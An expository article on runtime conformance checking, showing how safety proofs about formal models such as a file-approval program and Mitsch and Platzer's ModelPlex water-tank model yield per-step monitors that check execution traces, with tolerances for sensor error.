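# Runtime conformance checking: testing an execution trace against a proved safety envelope

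## Proofs about all runs and records of one run

Runtime conformance checking is a method for showing that one execution of a computer system was safe. It combines a mathematical proof about a *formal model* of the system, finished before the system starts, with a check that compares the record of the execution to that model. The formal model is a mathematical description of which steps the system may take. Researchers have developed such checks for distributed databases and for the controllers of physical machines, such as cars. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that reads files or sends messages through software tools, as long as someone can write down which actions are allowed in which circumstances.

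### A program that sends a file

Suppose a program handles a single file and may send it only after a person has approved it. Three true-or-false variables, *approved*, *queued* and *sent*, describe the program's situation at any moment. A *state* is one assignment of values to these variables, so the program has eight conceivable states. An *event* is what happens at one step, such as sending the file. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states or events in one execution. Either kind of record is enough for this program, because the starting state and the events determine every later state.

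Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, describes an algorithm as a state machine: a set of states, the correct initial states, a relation that fixes which states may follow which, and a condition on what must eventually happen. The condition on what must eventually happen plays no part in safety. In the formal model of the file program all three variables start out false, and there are three kinds of step:

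- *Approve* makes *approved* true and may happen at any time.
- *Queue* makes *queued* true and may happen only when *approved* is true.
- *Send* makes *sent* true and may happen only when *queued* is true.

A run of the model is a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ in which *s*₀ is an initial state and every pair (*s*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) is a permitted step.

A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of executions and calls it a safety property if every execution outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, once a program has sent an unapproved file, nothing it does later can undo that. Every violation therefore shows in a finite part of the trace, which makes a finite record useful as evidence. The requirement that the program eventually sends the file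 is instead a liveness property, which no finite record can refute.

The file program's safety property can be stated as a condition on each state: *if sent, then approved*. If the program sent the file before the approval, the state just after the sending would violate this condition. The variable *approved* records an earlier event, and Lamport recalls asserting in 1977 that adding variables can turn any safety property into an *invariant*, a condition that is true in every state of every execution.

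To prove an invariant, one looks for an *inductive invariant*, which is a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every permitted step and implies safety. The safety condition itself is not inductive, because a permitted step can break it. Suppose *queued* is true and the other two variables are false. The safety condition holds because the file has not been sent, but the model permits *Send*, which makes the condition false. No run of the model reaches the first of these states, but checking one step at a time cannot rule it out. The stronger condition *if queued or sent, then approved* is inductive. It holds at the start. *Approve* cannot break it, *Queue* happens only when *approved* is true, and *Send* happens only when *queued* is true, in which case the condition already implies that *approved* is true.

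Six of the eight states satisfy the safety condition, five satisfy the stronger inductive invariant, and runs of the model reach four. The five states and the steps the model permits between them form the *safety envelope*, the part of the model that the proof shows to be safe. No permitted step leads out of the envelope, so even a record that begins in the middle of a run is usable if its first state satisfies the invariant.

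A person can check all this by listing the eight states. A *model checker*, a program that exhaustively explores the states of a formal model, can do the same for much larger models. Lamport notes that most algorithms have infinitely many possible states, and for those the proof has to rely on the induction. People often write such proofs in a *proof assistant* like Lean or Isabelle, which checks every inference with a small trusted kernel.

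### One run against the model

*M* is the set of finite runs that the formal model permits, *P* is the set of finite runs in which nothing bad has happened, and *w* is the recorded run. Three kinds of verification each check a different relation among these.

| Method | Question | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Static verification | Is *M* ⊆ *P*? | all runs of a formal model |
| Runtime verification | Is *w* ∈ *P*? | one real run, against a property |
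| Conformance checking | Is *w* ∈ *M*? | one real run, against a formal model |

Static verification needs no execution, but a theorem about *M* does not apply to a program that departs from the model. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, a method for deriving runtime checks from proofs about physical controllers, warn that if the real system does not fit the model, "all bets are off". A further proof that the program implements the model would close this gap, and engineers have produced such proofs for a few systems, including the seL4 operating-system kernel. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, consider this daunting for distributed programs, partly because ordinary programming languages give no explicit control over which operations happen as one indivisible step.

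In runtime verification, a *monitor* follows an execution step by step and issues a verdict on it. Bollig (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification* that this is possible even without a model of the system. Chupilko and Kamkin (2013), in *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models*, place the technique between formal verification and testing. Like testing, it examines concrete executions, but it judges them by a formal criterion. Its verdicts do not cover runs that nobody observed.

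Conformance checking borrows from both, and its central argument fits in three lines:

> Every run of the formal model is safe.
> This run is a run of the formal model.
> Therefore this run was safe.

In symbols, if *M* ⊆ *P* and *w* ∈ *M*, then *w* ∈ *P*. Mitsch and Platzer state the argument in nearly these words. They say that ordinary runtime verification monitors a property without any prior proof, whereas their monitors test whether the model is adequate for the run. If it is, the proof applies to that run.

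It is fair to ask why anyone should take this detour when the monitor could test *w* ∈ *P* directly. For the file program the direct test is easy, and the two tests give different results:

| Recorded events | Safety condition | Conformance to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, Queue, Send | holds | passes |
| Approve, Send | holds | fails at Send |
| Queue, Approve, Send | holds | fails at Queue |
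| Queue, Send | fails at Send | fails at Queue |

When the program queues an unapproved file and then sends it, a monitor for the safety condition can raise the alarm only once the file has gone out. The conformance check fails one step earlier, when the program queues the file. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) uses this lead time for cars. The monitor raises the alarm when the car is about to leave the behaviour that the proof covers, while a fallback controller can still act. Passing the conformance check also means that every safety theorem about the model applies to the run, so a new theorem needs no new monitor.

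Harmless runs can also fail the check. A program that waits for approval and then sends the file without queueing it does no harm, but the model does not allow that run. Cirstea and colleagues found a real case in a program that detects when a distributed computation has finished. The program let a node send an ordinary message to itself, which the specification forbade, and changing either the program or the specification could resolve the mismatch. A failed check therefore means only that the proof does not apply to the run, and someone has to find out by other means whether the run caused harm or could have.

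### A correct proof, a correct check and a faithful record

Conformance to a model is worth little without a correct proof that every run of the model is safe. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework contains a consensus algorithm, a procedure by which several computers agree on a common sequence of entries. According to Cirstea and colleagues, engineers wrote a formal model of the algorithm from the source code, then corrected the model using traces from the existing tests. A model checker then found serious violations of key safety properties in the model, and new tests confirmed that the implementation had the same faults. Matching the model to the program had copied the program's errors into the model. A proof assistant would have rejected any proof that such a model was safe. But it could not detect a badly chosen theorem, so people have to judge whether *if sent, then approved*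 is what they wanted from the file program.

Showing that a recorded run is a run of the model requires a correct check. Cirstea and colleagues use TLA+, a language for writing state machines as mathematical formulas. Their tools log each variable update, and the model checker TLC searches the model's state graph for a path that matches the log. The path must begin in an initial state, and each later step must either be permitted by the model or leave all variables unchanged.

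One of their examples is two-phase commit, a protocol in which a manager may commit a transaction only when every participant has reported that it is prepared. The formal model keeps the set of participants that have reported, but a programmer might keep only a count. The count works until a participant waits too long for an answer and resends its message. The manager may then count that participant twice and commit too early. The theorem about the model is still true, but it does not apply to this program. Their method, trace validation, caught this kind of error reliably.

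The same claim also needs a faithful record, and the evidence for that is weaker. Cirstea and colleagues allow logs that omit some variables or events, and TLC fills the gaps with any values that fit. A log passes if at least one run compatible with it is also a run of the model. Suppose the file program logs three steps but records only that *sent* became true in the last one. The log passes, because TLC can supply an approval and a queueing for the blank steps, whatever the program did there. A log that gives only the number of steps rules out almost nothing. Passing with an incomplete log shows only that a safe run could have left that record, which is less than the three-line argument requires. The team says its method gives no formal guarantee, mainly because a programmer must decide where in the code to log a step.

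Fuller logs also reduce the number of states TLC has to explore. For a valid two-phase-commit trace of 73 entries with twelve participants, TLC explored 74 states when the log recorded all variables and events. When the log recorded only event names, TLC's default search explored about 2.5 million.

### Checking during the run and afterwards

A monitor can work *online*, while the system runs, or *offline*, on the finished record. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) describes the offline monitor as entirely independent of the system: it receives the trace once the system has stopped or enough events have accumulated, and adds little overhead beyond logging. An online monitor slows the system down. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists extra memory, processor time and possibly network bandwidth among its overheads. Unlike analysis of a finished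 log, an online monitor can trigger a countermeasure before the damage occurs.

The offline check can take hours if needed, and several people can repeat it on the same files without access to the machine on which the system ran. An operator can use both methods, with a fast monitor to stop bad steps and a slower check of the record for outsiders.

The word "offline" has a second use in this literature. Bollig, like Mitsch and Platzer, uses it for analysis done before the run, so for them the safety proof is offline and the monitor is online.

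### Sound and complete monitors

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) defines soundness and completeness for a monitor that may accept a trace, reject it or stay undecided. A monitor is *sound* for a property if every trace it accepts has the property and every trace it rejects lacks it. It is *satisfaction-complete* if it accepts every trace that has the property, *violation-complete* if it rejects every trace that lacks it, and *complete* if it does both.

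Aceto and colleagues assume that a monitor's verdict, once given, is final. Under this assumption, a monitor that follows a run of unknown length can be both sound and fully complete only for two trivial properties, the one that every trace has and the one that no trace has. If the empty trace, the record before anything has happened, has the property, a complete monitor must accept it. Because the verdict is final, the monitor has then accepted every possible continuation, so soundness implies that all traces have the property. If the empty trace lacks the property, the same reasoning shows that no trace has it.

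Researchers have responded by requiring less of monitors. Aceto and colleagues keep soundness but weaken completeness. For a safety property, a monitor can reject every violation, but it generally cannot accept a run still in progress, because the next step may violate the property. Bollig adds a third verdict, a question mark, which the monitor gives while the observations are inconclusive. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) uses a weaker notion of completeness, under which a sound and complete monitor must give its verdict as soon as every possible extension of what it has received would lead to the same verdict.

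An offline conformance check is easier because its trace has ended, and the checker only has to decide whether that finite sequence is a run of the model. It can consistently accept *Approve, Queue* and later reject a longer trace that begins with those steps. If the record contains every state and the checker can evaluate the model's conditions on each step, it can always give a correct yes or no answer.

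The three-line argument depends on the checker's "yes" answer. Accepting a run outside the model produces a false claim of safety, whereas rejecting a run inside it causes an unnecessary investigation. Incomplete logs make a "yes" less reliable, because TLC may correctly find that some run of the model fits the log even though the actual run was a different one.

### Where the idea came from

The proof half of the method goes back to Robert Floyd, who in 1967 attached formulas to the arrows of a flowchart and showed that each box preserves them. Tony Hoare recast the technique in 1969 as a logic that follows the structure of the program text. Lamport extended Floyd's approach in 1977 to programs with several processes and introduced the distinction between safety and liveness. Klaus Havelund and others established runtime verification as a lightweight way of checking execution traces, and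 it took its name from a 2001 workshop.

Several groups later checked traces against whole state machines. According to Cirstea and colleagues, Serdar Tasiran and others were the first to validate traces against a TLA+ specification, using traces from a hardware simulator, and a later team found a non-trivial bug in MongoDB by the same method. Trace validation is now part of the Confidential Consortium Framework's routine automated tests. Chupilko and Kamkin ran an executable reference model alongside the hardware design under test and matched the two outputs, which is difficult because a model is usually more abstract than the system and may produce events in a different order. Passing any of these checks does not by itself imply safety, since the reference may be unproved or the log incomplete. Mitsch and Platzer set out to make a pass imply safety for physical controllers. They started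 from a model already proved safe and had the theorem prover construct the runtime check together with a proof that the check is correct.

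## Deriving a per-step check from a safety proof

ModelPlex starts from formal models called *hybrid systems*, which must combine sudden changes, such as a computer setting a value, with continuous ones, such as water flowing or a car moving. Mitsch and Platzer presented the method in a 2014 paper, and their 2016 paper added full proofs and an automatic construction. Both papers explain the method using a water tank as an example.

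### The tank and its safety theorem

The tank overflows if the water level *x* exceeds a maximum *m*. From time to time a controller reads the level and chooses a flow *f*, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. At most ε seconds pass before the controller runs again, and a clock *t* measures the time since its last decision. Mitsch and Platzer write the model as a short program. One cycle has four parts, in this order:

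1. The assignment `f := ∗` gives *f* an arbitrary real number.
2. A test, which they mark with a question mark, requires *f* to be at least −1 and at most (*m* − *x*)/ε. A run that fails the test does not count as a run of the model.
3. The assignment `t := 0` resets the clock.
4. The physics stands in braces: `{ x′ = f, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 }`. The level changes at rate *f* and the clock at rate 1, for any length of time during which the conditions after the `&` remain true.

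A star after the whole cycle means it may repeat any number of times, including zero. Below, α stands for one cycle and α∗ for the repeated program.

Safety depends on the upper limit in the test. The tank has *m* − *x* of free space, and the controller may have to wait ε seconds before it can act again. A flow of (*m* − *x*)/ε would exactly fill the tank in that time. The model leaves the rest of the controller's strategy open, so a controller that always chooses half the permitted flow also fits the model.

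To state theorems about such programs, Mitsch and Platzer use *differential dynamic logic*, which has two operators for talking about runs:

- [α]*P*, read "box", is true in a state if *P* holds after **all** runs of α from that state.
- ⟨α⟩*P*, read "diamond", is true in a state if *P* holds after **at least one** run of α from that state.

Suppose *m* = 10, ε = 2 and the level is 8. Then [α](*x* ≤ 10) is true, because no permitted flow can overfill the tank in one cycle. The formula ⟨α⟩(*x* = 9) is also true, since a flow of 0.5 for two seconds raises the level to 9. But [α](*x* = 9) is false, because other permitted flows lead to other levels. Either operator can define the other, since ⟨α⟩*P* is true exactly when [α]¬*P* is false.

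The safety theorem has the form φ → [α∗]ψ. If the starting condition φ holds, the safety condition ψ holds after every run of the model, however many cycles it has. For the tank the theorem is

```
0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0  →  [α∗] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)
```

The proof uses an inductive invariant *J* that meets three conditions. *J* holds at the start (φ → *J*), each cycle preserves it (*J* → [α]*J*), and it implies safety (*J* → ψ).

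For the tank, *J* is 0 ≤ *x* ≤ *m*, so the first and third conditions are immediate. For the second, the level after *t* seconds is *x* + *ft*. If *f* is zero or negative, the level has not risen. If *f* is positive, the level is at most *x* + ((*m* − *x*)/ε) · ε, which equals *m*. The condition *x* ≥ 0 in the braces keeps the level from going below zero.

The proof assistant KeYmaera X checks proofs in this logic. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) reports that the core that must be correct for these proofs to be sound has fewer than 2,000 lines of code. KeYmaera X also calls an outside solver, such as Mathematica or Z3, for questions of pure real arithmetic, and that solver must normally be trusted too.

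### What a monitor of the level would miss

The simplest monitor would test ψ on every recorded state, which here means testing whether the level is between 0 and *m*. In the lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, Platzer objects that this check comes too late, as it did for the unapproved file.

Testing the invariant *J* gives an earlier warning than testing ψ if *J* is stronger, as it is for the file program. For the tank, *J* and ψ are the same, so the warning comes no earlier. Even when *J* is stronger, the warning may come too late, because the proof that each cycle preserves safety assumes that *J* holds when the cycle begins. Once *J* has failed, there is no guarantee that the controller can still prevent an overflow.

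These objections matter less to someone who reads a finished record and can no longer prevent anything, but Mitsch and Platzer raise another that still applies. The invariant describes what stays true when the model runs, but it doesn't describe how the real system moves from one state to the next. Suppose a record with *m* = 10 shows level 5, then two seconds of draining at flow −1, then level 9. Both levels are within the limits, so a monitor that checks only *J* accepts the record. Yet the tank gained four units of water when it should have lost two. Either the sensor is wrong or water is entering from a source the model omits, so theorems about the model can't be used to predict what will happen next.

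The check therefore has to examine steps as well as states.

### From two recorded states to arithmetic

Let *s* and *s*⁺ be two consecutive recorded states, and let ρ(α∗) be the set of pairs of states that some run of α∗ connects. The exact condition to check is (*s*, *s*⁺) ∈ ρ(α∗). A program cannot evaluate this directly, because ρ(α∗) is an infinite set of pairs of real-valued states. Mitsch and Platzer translate the condition first into a formula of their logic and then into plain arithmetic.

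The formula needs names for the values in both states. The variables *x*, *f* and *t* stand for the values in the earlier state, and new variables *x*⁺, *f*⁺ and *t*⁺ stand for those in the later one. The abbreviation Υ⁺ means *x* = *x*⁺ ∧ *f* = *f*⁺ ∧ *t* = *t*⁺. The condition then becomes

```
⟨α∗⟩ Υ⁺
```

The formula requires the model to have at least one run from the earlier state that ends with exactly the values recorded in the later state. The box operator would be wrong here because the model permits many flows, and a formula that required every run to end in the recorded state would reject almost every record.

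Mitsch and Platzer prove that (*s*, *s*⁺) ∈ ρ(α∗) holds exactly when the pair satisfies ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺, provided the two states differ only in variables that α∗ can change. The proof relies mainly on the new variables not occurring in the model. No run can alter them, so a run that ends with *x* = *x*⁺ has reached the recorded value.

This formula still contains a loop, an arbitrary choice and a differential equation. Evaluating it during a run would mean searching for a suitable run of the model. Mitsch and Platzer replace it with a conjunction of arithmetic conditions, which they call *F*:

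| Condition | Part of the model it comes from | What a violation means |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε | the choice of flow and the test | the controller chose a forbidden flow |
| *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺ | the differential equation | the water did not behave as modelled |
| *x* ≥ 0 and *x*⁺ ≥ 0 | the condition *x* ≥ 0 | a recorded level is physically impossible |
| 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε | the clock | the controller ran too late, or the clock is wrong |

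*F* is the monitor condition. A monitor only has to substitute the recorded numbers into *F* and evaluate it, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. Deciding whether such a formula is true for *all* numbers can take doubly exponential time, so ModelPlex does that kind of work before the run.

*F* only has to imply ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺, not be equivalent to it. A stricter formula may reject some runs of the model, but it never accepts a step that the model forbids.

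### How a failed proof yields the check

A careful person could read *F* off the model, but Mitsch and Platzer point out two mistakes that are easy to make. The model contains `t := 0`, which suggests the condition *t*⁺ = 0. That would be wrong, because the clock keeps running after the reset. It is also easy to test *x* ≥ 0 at only one end of the step, although the model requires it throughout. ModelPlex avoids such mistakes by having the theorem prover derive the formula:

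1. Take the model from the safety theorem φ → [α∗]ψ and form the goal ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺.
2. Try to prove this goal for all values of the variables. At each step, a rule of the logic replaces the goal with a simpler one that implies it.
3. When only arithmetic is left, discard whatever is always true. The conjunction of the goals that remain is *F*.

The proof attempt cannot succeed because the new variables can take any values, but the model cannot reach every state. The remaining goals are the conditions on *s* and *s*⁺ that would complete the proof.

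The derivation for the tank begins by removing the loop. Running one cycle is one way to run the repeated program, so ⟨α⟩*P* implies ⟨α∗⟩*P*, and the prover can work on a single cycle. The arbitrary assignment `f := ∗` becomes "there is a number *f* such that", and the test adds the condition −1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε.

Next comes the differential equation, whose solution after *T* seconds is *x* + *fT*. The prover replaces the equation with the claim that there is a duration *T* ≥ 0 with these properties:

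```
x + f·r ≥ 0  and  r ≤ ε     for every moment r from 0 to T
x⁺ = x + f·T,   f⁺ = f,   t⁺ = T
```

The last line requires the flow *f* to be *f*⁺ and the duration *T* to be *t*⁺, so the prover substitutes those values and the phrases "there is" disappear. The phrase "for every moment" remains. Since the level changes linearly, it is non-negative throughout if it is non-negative at both ends. The prover reaches the same result by *quantifier elimination*, a mechanical procedure for removing "for every" and "there is" from statements about real numbers, which leaves *F*.

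*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to safety rules for self-driving cars, describes the result as a proof that can only be finished at runtime. The new variables have no values until two measured states supply them. If the arithmetic conditions hold for those values, the proof for that step is complete.

In the tank's derivation, only the removal of the loop makes the check stricter than necessary. Suppose a flow of 0.5 raises the level from 8 to 9 in a two-second cycle, then from 9 to 9.5 in a one-second cycle. If the log omits the middle state, two cycles of the model can still produce the change from 8 to 9.5, so ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺ is true. But *F* rejects the pair, because 8 + 0.5 × 1 is not 9.5. Using *F* therefore requires a log entry for every control cycle.

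Mitsch and Platzer also prove that an algorithm can always construct the monitor when each cycle of the model consists of a controller followed by differential equations, with no further loops inside, and the equations have solutions that the prover can write down.

The same derivation works without any physics. Platzer's slides show how to treat a model that offers a choice, such as an aircraft that may either climb or descend. The prover derives one formula for each option and joins them with "or". For the file program, which has three kinds of step and no differential equation, this gives

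```
   ( approved⁺             ∧  queued⁺ = queued      ∧  sent⁺ = sent )      (Approve)
∨  ( approved ∧ queued⁺    ∧  approved⁺ = approved  ∧  sent⁺ = sent )      (Queue)
∨  ( queued ∧ sent⁺        ∧  approved⁺ = approved  ∧  queued⁺ = queued )  (Send)
```

If the program queues an unapproved file, all three lines are false. The Approve line is false because *approved*⁺ is false, the Queue line because *approved* is false, and the Send line because *queued* was false before the step. The equations are as necessary as the permissions, because without them a step that approved the file and also sent it would pass as an approval.

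### Why passing every step implies safety

The check looks at two states at a time, whereas the safety theorem is about whole runs. Theorem 1 of Mitsch and Platzer connects them. It has four hypotheses about a recorded sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ:

- The safety theorem φ → [α∗]ψ is valid.
- The first state *s*₀ satisfies φ.
- All the states agree on every variable that α∗ does not change.
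- Every pair (*s*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) with *i* < *n* satisfies ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺.

The conclusion is that *s*ₙ satisfies ψ.

The proof shows by induction on *n* that (*s*₀, *s*ₙ) ∈ ρ(α∗), which means that a single run of the model leads from the first state to the last. For *n* = 0 this is trivial, because zero repetitions of the cycle lead from *s*₀ to itself. If some run leads from *s*₀ to *s*ₙ and the pair (*s*ₙ, *s*ₙ₊₁) passes the check, then by the equivalence between the formula and the set of pairs, another run leads from *s*ₙ to *s*ₙ₊₁. Both runs consist of whole cycles, so together they form one run of α∗ from *s*₀ to *s*ₙ₊₁. By the safety theorem, every run from a state satisfying φ ends in a state satisfying ψ. Since *s*₀ satisfies φ, the last state is safe.

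The theorem still holds if the monitor tests *F*, because *F* implies ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺. It also covers every recorded state, since it applies to each prefix of the trace. Covering what the real tank did between recorded states requires further assumptions about the physics.

Someone who verifies a record has to confirm the hypotheses, including the easily overlooked one that the first state satisfies φ. The per-step check does not establish this, so it needs a separate test. This test is especially important with the 2014 version of the monitor, which is an implication whose premise is a set of known facts about constants, such as ε > 0. If the recorded ε were zero or negative, the premise would be false and the implication would be true of any two states.

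The theorem also requires the states to agree on the unchanged variables, such as the constants *m* and ε in the tank model. If an operator raised *m* from 10 to 12 halfway through the run, each step might pass with the value of *m* at the time, but the theorem would not apply. Mitsch and Platzer show that the monitor can include such variables, which adds conditions like *m*⁺ = *m*. Variables that don't appear in the model, the property or the monitor, such as the water temperature, may change freely.

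A further corollary is that a passing trace also preserves the invariant *J*, which is useful when a check has to resume in the middle of a record.

### A trace that fails without an overflow

Take a tank with *m* = 10 and ε = 2, and a record of three control cycles that begins at level 8:

| Cycle | Level before | Highest permitted flow | Recorded flow | Duration | Level after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
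| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 s | 9 | passes |
| 2 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 s | 9.5 | passes |
| 3 | 9.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 s | 9.9 | fails |

In cycle 3, the water level matched the model (9.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 9.9), and the controller ran again in time. Only the flow condition failed, because the flow of 0.4 exceeded the limit of (10 − 9.5)/2 = 0.25. The level still stayed below 10, so a monitor that checked only the level would have accepted the whole record.

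The rejection is still correct. The controller ran again one second after choosing a flow of 0.4, but the model guarantees only that it runs again within two seconds. Two seconds at that flow would have raised the level to 10.3. If the model allowed a flow of 0.4 at level 9.5, it would also include the run that ends at 10.3. The safety theorem would then be false, so no safety proof for a model with this timing could cover the controller's choice.

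If the controller usually runs every second, an engineer might set ε = 1. The limit at level 9.5 would then be 0.5 and cycle 3 would pass, but cycle 1 would fail because it lasted two seconds.

The failure affects only one step. Level 9.9 satisfies the invariant, so the check can restart from there, and the theorem covers the rest of the run if every later step passes. The recorded levels never exceeded 10, but the record does not support the claim that the controller stayed within the safety envelope.

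Other failures point to a flaw in the model. Suppose the controller leaves the drain open when the tank is empty. The record shows a flow of −1 for one second and a level that stays at 0, but *F* requires the level to be −1. The model allows no time to pass with a negative flow and an empty tank, so the check fails even though the event is harmless.

Platzer gives another example with a bouncing ball. If the model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground, one can prove that it never rises above its starting height. A real ball does not rise above that height either, but it loses speed at every bounce. The proof therefore does not apply to the real ball, which violates the monitors derived from this model.

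A check of the equation *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺ would often fail in practice, because real sensor readings almost never satisfy it exactly. Practical monitors need tolerances, which must also appear in the formal model and its proof.

### Testing a decision before it takes effect

*F* is a *model monitor*, which checks a whole cycle, including the physics. It can reject cycle 3 only when the next reading arrives, a second after the controller made the bad decision. A *controller monitor* runs before any command reaches the valve, and compares the state just before the decision with the state just after it.

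The construction is almost the same. Mitsch and Platzer split the cycle α into a controller part, α_ctrl, and a physical part, and they write *H* for the condition that limits the physical part. For the tank, α_ctrl consists of the choice of flow, the test and the clock reset, and *H* is *x* ≥ 0 ∧ *t* ≤ ε. The goal for the prover is

```
⟨α_ctrl⟩ (Υ⁺ ∧ H)
```

Here Υ⁺ covers only the variables that the controller changes, *f* and *t*. With ε > 0, the goal reduces to −1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε, *t*⁺ = 0 and *x* ≥ 0. The condition *t*⁺ = 0 is correct here because no time passes during the decision, but it would be a mistake in the model monitor.

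The formula includes *H* because a differential equation may run for zero seconds, but only if its condition, *H*, holds at the start. If a decision made *H* false, the model could not continue.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the state before the decision satisfies *J* and the controller monitor accepts the decision, then the state after the decision also satisfies *J*, and the modeled physics can continue in at least one way. As long as the real physics follows the model, the cycle then ends in a safe state. In the example, this monitor would have rejected the flow of 0.4 while the level was still 9.5, and a fallback controller could have substituted a safe flow.

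The monitor needs only the values before and after the decision, so it does not matter how the controller arrived at them. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses this to monitor a car whose decisions come from a neural network. For a simple car that chooses its velocity *v*, with position *p*, the monitor condition is

```
p⁺ = p  ∧  p + T·v⁺ > 0  ∧  t⁺ = 0
```

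The formula requires that the decision leave the car's position unchanged, that the position still be positive after time *T* at the new velocity, and that the clock restart. It does not include the network's weights or training.

A controller monitor cannot replace the model monitor. Mitsch and Platzer showed this by simulating a tank with *m* = 1 and a controller that ran every two seconds. At second 4, the controller chose an unsafe flow, and the controller monitor rejected it immediately. Between seconds 12 and 14, the simulation added an inflow of 1/20 per second that the model did not include. The controller monitor did not detect this because the controller's chosen flow was permitted. The model monitor detected the discrepancy at second 14, while the level was still safe. ModelPlex also has prediction monitors, which test whether a decision would remain safe under a limited disturbance.

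The model monitor is sufficient for a finished record of the tank, because *F* already contains the limit on the flow. If the log contains only the controller's inputs and decisions, a verifier can evaluate only the controller monitor, and a pass does not establish whether the physics followed the model.

### Case studies and monitor sizes

Mitsch and Platzer built monitors for the tank and for four models that earlier projects had proved safe: adaptive cruise control, speed-limit control for cars, collision avoidance for a ground robot, and the European Train Control System (ETCS). They used two provers, the older KeYmaera 3 and its successor KeYmaera X. The sizes below are the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in each formula. A dash means that Mitsch and Platzer reported no such monitor.

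| Formal model | Steps in safety proof | Controller monitor, KeYmaera 3 | Controller monitor, KeYmaera X | Model monitor, KeYmaera 3 | Model monitor, KeYmaera X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 38 | 20 | 12 | 32 | 58 |
| Cruise control | 969 | 84 | 78 | 1,111 | – |
| Speed limit | 410 | 2,452 | 163 | 19,850 | – |
| Robot | 3,350 | 121 | 108 | – | – |
| ETCS | 193 | 153 | – | – | – |

A long safety proof does not necessarily lead to a large monitor. The robot has the longest proof by far, yet its controller monitor is smaller than the one for the speed limit. With the older prover, much of the size came from splitting a proof into many branches and repeating nearly the same conditions on each. Mitsch and Platzer used Mathematica to simplify the result, but that simplification was unverified, so they had to prove the simplified formula correct again. This took 226,543 proof steps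 for the speed-limit controller monitor.

KeYmaera X rewrites the formula in place on a single branch and produces a correctness proof along the way, which makes the second proof unnecessary. All four controller monitors it produced were smaller than their predecessors, and the one for the speed limit shrank by a factor of 15. The tank's model monitor, however, grew from 32 operators to 58.

The evidence is weaker for model monitors than for controller monitors. In 2016 KeYmaera X could not yet handle all the differential equations involved, so the evaluation reports a model monitor from the new prover only for the tank. The two model monitors for cars came from the older prover. A computer can easily evaluate a formula with 19,850 operators on a finished record, but a person could hardly review it, so confidence in the formula has to come from its correctness proof.

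The evaluation measures how hard the monitors are to construct. Mitsch and Platzer monitored only simulations of the tank, so the case studies do not show how often a real car or train would fail the check. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the approach to a controller in Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles. Its model of a vehicle following waypoints has the same structure as the tank model, a loop with a control step followed by continuous motion.

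## Sensor noise, missing data and the time between samples

The water tank's monitor condition *F* needs tolerances because gauges misread the level and valves deliver slightly more or less than the controller ordered. A log also doesn't record what happens between its entries. A monitor can allow for this only by treating many histories of the tank as possible instead of one. What a pass proves then depends on whether the monitor requires *some* of those histories to be safe or *all* of them.

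### Readings with a known error

Suppose the gauge is never wrong by more than Δ. Let *x* be the true level and *x̂* the reading. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, make the monitor look for an explanation of each pair of readings. It accepts the pair if the model can move from some level within Δ of the first reading to some level within Δ of the second:

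```
∃x ( |x − x̂| ≤ Δ  ∧  ⟨α⟩ ∃x⁺ Υ⁺ )
```

The sign ∃ means "there is". Each cycle α now ends by taking a new reading. Υ⁺ compares that reading with the recorded one, while ∃x⁺ leaves the true level open. The prover removes both quantifiers before the run. For the tank, the equation *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺ turns into a tolerance of 2Δ, because either reading may be off by Δ:

```
|x̂⁺ − (x̂ + f⁺·t⁺)| ≤ 2Δ
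```

Suppose *m* = 10 and ε = 2. In one step, the gauge reads 8, the controller sets a flow of 0.5 for two seconds, and the gauge then reads 9.08. The model predicts a rise of exactly 1.

| Assumed error Δ | Second readings the monitor accepts | Result for 9.08 | True rise the readings allow | Highest permitted flow at reading 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 only | fails | 1.08 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 8.96 to 9.04 | fails | 1.04 to 1.12 | 0.97 |
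| 0.05 | 8.90 to 9.10 | passes | 0.98 to 1.18 | 0.925 |
| 0.25 | 8.50 to 9.50 | passes | 0.58 to 1.58 | 0.625 |

If the gauge can err by 0.05, the alarms in the top two rows are false. Setting Δ to 0.25 also avoids them, but then the water may have risen by up to 1.58. An unknown pipe could have added 0.29 units per second, more than half the chosen flow, and the step would still pass.

The last column shows what the controller gives up. The explanation the monitor finds may not be what happened, so even if it ends at a safe level, the true level may be unsafe. Mitsch and Platzer therefore require a stronger proof before the run. It must show that if every level within Δ of the current reading satisfies the invariant *J*, then after any cycle of the model every level within Δ of the next reading does too. They call such a model *contraction-safe*. The true level is always within Δ of the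 reading, so it is safe whichever explanation the monitor found.

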